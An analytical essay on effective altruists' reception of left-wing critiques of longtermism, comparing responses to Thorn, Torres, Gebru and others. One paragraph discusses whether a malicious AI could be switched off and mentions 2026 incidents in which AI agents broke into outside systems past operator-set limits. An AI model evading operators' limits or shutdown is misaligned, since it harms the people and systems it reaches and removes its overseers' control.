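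The commenter added that a high risk of extinction strengthens the objection, because it makes humanity less likely to last long enough to have an enormous future. Häberli agreed that there was a trade-off and that Pascal's mugging is relevant to longtermist philosophy, but doubted that Thorn had made this argument. Her story seemed to rely on the absurd odds of stopping Super Hitler, and she didn't discuss how big the future might plausibly be. The commenter admitted they hadn't seen the video. Häberli is probably right about what Thorn said, though the commenter's objection is probably the better one.

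Häberli also argued that the case for most work on existential risk needs only the "more than a trillion" future lives that Thorn mentions, and that a population of 10 billion would reach that number in 800 years. The correct figure is 8,000 years, since a trillion lives is 100 generations of 10 billion people, assuming each generation lives 80 years.

A future of 8,000 years is still not absurd, though it is longer than all of recorded history. But the correction matters to the trade-off, because if the risk stayed at 1 in 6 every century, humanity would have about a 23% chance of lasting 800 years and only about a one in two million chance of lasting 8,000. Longtermists can answer that the danger will fall once people learn to manage it, but then they have to defend that prediction as well as the 1 in 6 estimate.

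Another participant in the thread instead doubted whether anyone can know how their actions will affect the far future. Education and democracy programmes might cause political instability, and research on AI risk might help produce a dangerous AI. Large stakes are no reason to prefer an action that is as likely to make things worse as better. Häberli's figures don't address this doubt. It also applies to some near-term charity, though a charity can at least check whether fewer children died.

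### Existential risk without longtermism

Häberli also argued that Thorn conflates longtermism with existential risk reduction. Many people who work on these risks want to protect people alive today or their grandchildren, or hold only a common-sense belief that the future matters. Häberli guessed that this is true of most of them, but knew of no poll to support the guess.

A later survey, Pedersen and Moss's *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, partly supports this. They asked effective altruists whether they agreed that effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good. The average answer was neutral, with many people on each side. Yet AI risk tied with global health as the highest-rated cause, and about 70% called AI risk a top or near-top priority, so a good number of its supporters must reject or doubt strong longtermism. But when a reader suggested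 that people who expect dangerous AI soon don't need longtermism, Pedersen and Moss replied that respondents who agreed with the statement rated AI risk considerably higher.

If only present lives count, whether a project to reduce extinction risk does more good than the health programme depends on how much it reduces the risk. In the table above, a reduction of one in a billion saves eight people in expectation, far fewer than the health programme. A reduction of one in a million would save 8,000, which is more than the programme. The commenter who had pressed the mugging objection accepted that extinction only has to be very bad, not astronomically bad, to be worth preventing. But the commenter, a vegan, thought outsiders would distrust this defence from convinced longtermists, much as people distrust a vegan who claims to object only to one cruel kind of farming.

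### Abortion and the off switch

Thorn said that *What We Owe the Future* has "almost zero" discussion of reproductive rights, and that a book about duties to unborn people should open by telling readers not to use it to criminalise abortion. Häberli found the passage where MacAskill says nearly this. In it, MacAskill calls having children a deeply personal choice and opposes governments "limiting access to contraception or banning abortion". Thorn's "almost zero" is defensible by word count, but it gave Häberli the false impression that MacAskill didn't care.

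Another commenter thought the passage read like a throwaway remark, because nothing before it leads to that conclusion and MacAskill never returns to it. This person argued that if future lives have great value, a longtermist's support for abortion must depend on the facts of each case, which would not reassure the book's mostly progressive readers. Häberli answered that about 86% of people in Britain support a right to abortion, so a brief mention was enough. That reasoning works for British readers, but the book also came out in the United States, two months after the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion there. MacAskill could have explained why valuing future people doesn't justify forcing anyone to have children.

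Forum users gave less attention to Thorn's reported claim that people could stop a malicious AI by turning off its hardware. The viewer who called the claim shallow did not explain why. Thorn is right that the most capable AI systems run on specialised chips, mostly in data centres that people control. But those people can stop a malicious AI in time only if they notice that something is wrong, find every copy of the program and are willing to shut down machines that others depend on. In the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems, the agents got past limits their operators had set, but this does not show that the operators were unable to turn them off.

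## How the reception compares with that of Torres, Gebru and other critics

Émile Torres had made several of Thorn's objections to longtermism two years before her video, but effective altruists received them much less warmly from Torres than from Thorn. Torres, a philosopher and historian of ideas, belonged to the movement for about a decade before turning against it. In 2021, writing as Phil Torres, they published a short book against longtermism and then essays in Current Affairs and Aeon.

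Torres argued that if the future could contain trillions of good lives, almost any present loss looks small beside it. In Current Affairs, Torres called this an "abstract numbers game" that gives longtermists a "moral excuse" to play down atrocities. The worry is mainly that people who think they are protecting a future paradise may find it hard to say what they would refuse to do for it. Crary later took up this argument, comparing longtermists' reasoning to that of twentieth-century dictators who justified atrocities by the utopias they expected to build.

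### The replies to Torres on longtermism

In *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, Belfield (2021) accepted many of the criticisms of Nick Bostrom, whose early papers shaped the study of existential risk. But he argued that Ord and others had since restated longtermism without Bostrom's more unusual assumptions. A longtermist doesn't have to be a total utilitarian, someone who wants to maximise the sum of everyone's wellbeing. Nor does a longtermist have to hope for digital people and space colonies, since trillions of people could still live if humanity never left Earth.

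Torres had also denied that a tiny cut in the risk of extinction, such as from 0.001% to 0.0001%, could be worth as much as rescuing thousands of people. Belfield replied, much as Häberli later did to Thorn, that the real risks are far larger. But the cut in Torres's example would, in expectation, save 72,000 of the people alive today, so the example doesn't depend on future people. Anyone who rejects the comparison has to explain why a small chance of saving everyone is worth less than its expected value.

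Belfield was less convincing on whether longtermists would have to commit mass murder to prevent extinction. He answered that this is a classic objection to every form of consequentialism, the view that only results make actions right or wrong, and that longtermists don't have to be consequentialists. That is true, but a longtermist with a rule against killing still has to say whether the rule holds when the whole future is at stake.

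The longest reply was Balwit's *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* (2021), which she wrote for outsiders who kept asking about the essays. Her best evidence is that Torres left context out of quotations from Bostrom. Torres quoted Bostrom as saying that reducing existential risk should be priority "number one, two, three and four" but left out the opening qualification, "for standard utilitarians". Torres also quoted Bostrom's description of a recoverable catastrophe as "a small misstep for mankind" but left out the next sentence, in which Bostrom suggests viewing the collapse of civilisation as unimaginably bad too.

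A third quotation came from the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who had written that saving a life in a rich country might do more for future generations than saving one in a poor country. Torres thought such reasoning could support white supremacy. Balwit pointed out that Beckstead meant this only "all else being equal", that donations go further in poor countries, and that Beckstead had given to global poverty charities while a student. This context is important for understanding what Beckstead believed, but his argument still makes the value of saving people depend partly on how rich their country is, which is uncomfortable.

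Balwit also argued that longtermists write about the dangers of fanaticism and are unusually careful in practice not to cause harm. FTX collapsed less than a year later. Nobody has shown that longtermism caused the fraud, but Bankman-Fried's case suggests that a donor's stated concern for humanity is weak evidence of how he will behave.

Some Forum users tried to answer Torres by looking at what longtermists do. In a thread called *Phil Torres’ article*, one commenter wrote that present and future people might have conflicting interests in theory, but that preventing pandemics and nuclear war helps both. Another replied that this should worry a movement that says it acts on its reasoning, because its members were either not following the theory or had not noticed the trade-offs. The first commenter thought there was a simpler explanation, that the best ways to help the far future happen to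 be good for people now and there is still plenty of that work to do.

Torres did get one important concession. A co-director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, posting as Sean_o_h under Belfield's reply, agreed that people from elite British universities and the San Francisco Bay Area should not shape the long-term future on everyone's behalf. He said such a group would probably miss important values and its plans would lack legitimacy. This is close to Thorn's complaint about who defines progress. But Sean_o_h thought Torres's hostile approach made the problem harder to fix, because it put off the outsiders the field needed and strengthened the people who disagreed with him.

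### MacAskill, Bankman-Fried and the Anthropic listing

Torres criticised the movement's leaders in *The Grift Brothers*, published in Truthdig the month after FTX collapsed. MacAskill had just written that effective altruists had emphasised integrity for years. Torres found this hard to believe because the movement had encouraged graduates to earn to give, even at organisations MacAskill himself called immoral. Torres also thought the leaders' modest image was false, citing Bankman-Fried's $40 million penthouse in the Bahamas and the Centre for Effective Altruism's purchase of Wytham Abbey, a grand house near Oxford. Torres advised readers who wanted to do good to "steer clear of EA".

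Effective altruists don't seem to have answered this essay directly. *A personal statement on FTX* (2022), by MacAskill, had already linked to passages written before the collapse in which he, Ord and others warned against thinking that the ends justify the means. These passages are good evidence against Torres's claim that the community "always lacked integrity", but they can't show that anyone applied the warnings to a major donor. Effective altruists' writing about careers also gives both sides some support. MacAskill's academic work considered the case for taking jobs at immoral organisations, while 80,000 Hours advised against harmful jobs.

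Torres repeated many of these charges in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026), two months before the AI company Anthropic sold shares to the public. Torres called Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and predicted that the listing would bring EA billions of dollars. The prediction is plausible, since some of EA's largest donors were early investors. Whether it is bad news depends on one's view of EA's work, but even a supporter could worry about donors whose wealth rises with the value of a company their grantees may need to criticise.

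### Gebru on the money behind AI safety

Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who studies the harms AI does now, especially to marginalised groups. She says Google fired her over a paper on the dangers of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In her 2022 Wired article *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, she argued that EA had helped cause the race to build such systems.

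Gebru's argument begins with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined idea of AI that could do most intellectual work people can. Wealthy people who feared a dangerous AGI paid for attempts to build a beneficial one. OpenAI, founded with this aim, released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, and other companies hurried to build larger models. The results included hateful text, disinformation and abusive images. Gebru argued that research went where the funding was, and pointed to the $704 million Anthropic had raised by then, mostly from EA's billionaires. She preferred projects like Te Hiku Media, which builds language technology for Māori speakers under a licence meant to ensure that they benefit first from their own data.

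The weakest part is her list of funders, which includes Musk and Peter Thiel. Her evidence for their connection to EA is that they spoke at its conferences and that Musk praised longtermism.

The Forum user who reposted Gebru's essay proposed a database of misinformation about EA in major publications. One commenter called this a waste of effective altruists' time and dismissed such articles without answering Gebru's arguments. Another agreed with her about the harms of existing AI but thought she was wrong to conclude that investors had co-opted safety research just because they also funded it. The same commenter said the best way to disprove her theory would be to work on the problems she raised, such as propaganda, exploited data workers and the concentration of power. The post scored −5, though voters may have been objecting to the proposed database.

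Some of the best support for Gebru's account comes from a defence of EA. *Alice Crary's Bad Criticisms Of Effective Altruism* reproduces a list of longtermists' achievements that includes helping to found Anthropic and developing reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The list describes this technique as the key breakthrough behind ChatGPT. A commenter objected that one could use the same record to argue that EA helped start an AI arms race. These facts show that EA money and researchers helped make the technology commercially useful, but they don't show whether the work made AI safer overall.

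Other effective altruists wanted to cooperate with Gebru. In *how to engage with ai 4 social justice actors*, a Forum user described researchers like her as natural allies because they also worry about a few companies controlling powerful technology. A commenter doubted that Gebru could be persuaded and suggested writing for her readers instead.

### TESCREAL

Gebru and Torres made their joint case in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are movements that hope to enhance human beings, settle space or create superhuman intelligence. Torres explained in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that people like Bostrom were connected to several of the seven at once, and that listing them all each time had become unmanageable.

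In the paper, Gebru and Torres trace the ideal behind AGI to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that racism, ableism and other attitudes of the eugenicists remain common among people building AGI, and that these people use talk of "safety" to avoid accountability. They also argue that nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, because testers need a defined task to check it against. They therefore want researchers to build AI for defined tasks.

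Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, thought the label described something real. The AI pessimist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the technology investor Marc Andreessen disagree about whether to pause AI research, but both assume that AI will transform the future and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread through space. Brennan compared this to Republicans and Democrats, who share assumptions about elections and free speech that a medieval peasant would notice at once. But Brennan objected to treating everyone who accepts one of the seven ideas as accepting them all. The 2024 EA Survey supports this objection, since effective altruists were divided even over strong longtermism.

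Brennan also argued that Torres and longtermists mostly disagree about facts. Someone who expects AI to threaten extinction within 30 years will work on AI, while someone who doesn't may work on climate change. Longtermism could even make climate change more important, because Ord estimates a one in a thousand chance that climate change will cause extinction. Brennan added that slowing or stopping technological innovation, as Torres called for, would itself lead to many deaths, including those of disabled people who depend on medical technology.

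This is a strong reply to Torres, Brennan's main subject, but it barely addresses the joint paper's claims about eugenics and testing. The eugenics claim is the weaker objection to EA, because an idea can have ugly origins and still be right, but the testing problem would remain even without the concept of TESCREAL.

### Thorn and the other left-wing critics

Thorn shares Torres and Gebru's concerns that rich donors have too much power over what counts as doing good and that a narrow group speaks for future people. She had read Torres, who had been calling longtermism dangerous since 2021, but she does not present EA as part of a single dangerous ideology. One Forum commenter counted at least two points where she said Torres had gone too far or been unfair to EA.

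The YouTuber John the Duncan made a much harsher video. In the comments on a post by lauren, one viewer wrote that it might be "the worst criticism of EA out there". The viewer complained that its argument relied on Marxist historical materialism, the theory that material conditions drive history. They also objected to John's claim that rationing care during the pandemic by quality-adjusted life years, a measure that combines length of life with health, amounted to murdering disabled people. The viewer could find no source for this claim in the video or its bibliography. They also mocked John for having a picture of Mao on his wall, and another user replied that hypocrisy doesn't make a criticism wrong.

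Amy Schiller, who wrote *The Price of Humanity*, made a more philosophical case against EA in an interview with the comedian Adam Conover. She argued that philanthropy should help people flourish and create things together, and that EA reduces human worth to survival. Forum users found several mistakes in the interview. Conover said he had lost faith in GiveWell because it recommended AI safety work but not climate work, apparently confusing it with another EA organisation. Schiller recommended giving people money without seeming to know that many effective altruists support GiveDirectly.

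At least one complaint was about what charity is for rather than about facts. The commenter was appalled that Conover wondered whether his donations for mosquito nets should have gone to a museum or a community garden. The most detailed critic had only skimmed the second half, where Schiller set out her own proposals.

More left-wing critics have written about EA in recent months. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. Scharpf (2026), in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, writes that effective altruists did not invent cost-effective philanthropy. Both arguments resemble Thorn's comparison of EA with nineteenth-century philanthropy.

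Jacobin goes further than Thorn in accepting EA's basic idea. Its November article concedes that the Against Malaria Foundation is a better place to donate than many competitors, but objects that EA now puts supporting its own subculture ahead of its principles. EA usually favours problems that are important, neglected and tractable. Jacobin argues that AI safety is not neglected, because Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it listed, and not tractable, because nobody has a reliable technical plan.

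The point about neglect is mistaken, since a company's market value is not money spent on safety. Useful progress is also possible without a complete plan. Jacobin's argument that safety research often makes AI more capable is better, and effective altruists have made it too.

### Why Thorn got a warmer welcome

Forum users tended to credit Thorn's accuracy. A viewer of John the Duncan's video wrote that hers was better "not just because it was less harsh in tone", but because it treated the subject more accurately. The complaints about Thorn, who had read MacAskill's and Ord's books, included nothing close to Balwit's examples of shortened quotations. Another dispute concerned Torres's claim that MacAskill had lied about getting advice from five climate experts. *A Letter to the Bulletin of Atomic Scientists* says the magazine published the claim after seeing evidence that it was false.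 The Bulletin declined to correct it, saying that an editor's note provided balance.

But Thorn made mistakes too, for instance about MacAskill and abortion, and viewers forgave them. Knowing the subject didn't guarantee a friendly reception either. Crary had published *Against ‘Effective Altruism’* in 2021 and later debated Singer in person, yet one Forum user called her claims "extremely bizarre". A commenter objected that the post attacked a critic without trying to understand her.

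There is also good evidence that Thorn's manner helped the video's reception. Sean_o_h agreed with Torres's criticism of a narrow elite planning everyone's future but was "deeply frustrated" by the approach, whereas several viewers simply praised Thorn for raising a similar point. The two highest-scoring comments in that 2021 thread, with 219 and 199 points, were mainly about Torres's conduct. A commenter on Balwit's reply suspected that Torres's tone was partly why longtermists were overlooking a very strong objection, that saving a life matters more than creating one.

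Thorn also asked effective altruists for very little. Torres wanted people to leave the movement, and Gebru and Torres wanted researchers to stop trying to build AGI. Even Cremer and Kemp, who wanted to reform their field from within, faced more hostility than Thorn did.

Thorn probably benefited from releasing her video after FTX collapsed, but Gebru's Wired essay and *The Grift Brothers* also came out after the collapse. Torres had years of personal disputes with some of the people replying, so the responses to Torres and Thorn are harder to compare. Accuracy seems to better explain why effective altruists preferred Thorn's video to John the Duncan's or Conover's. Her milder manner and smaller demands better explain why they welcomed points from her that they had accepted only grudgingly from Torres.
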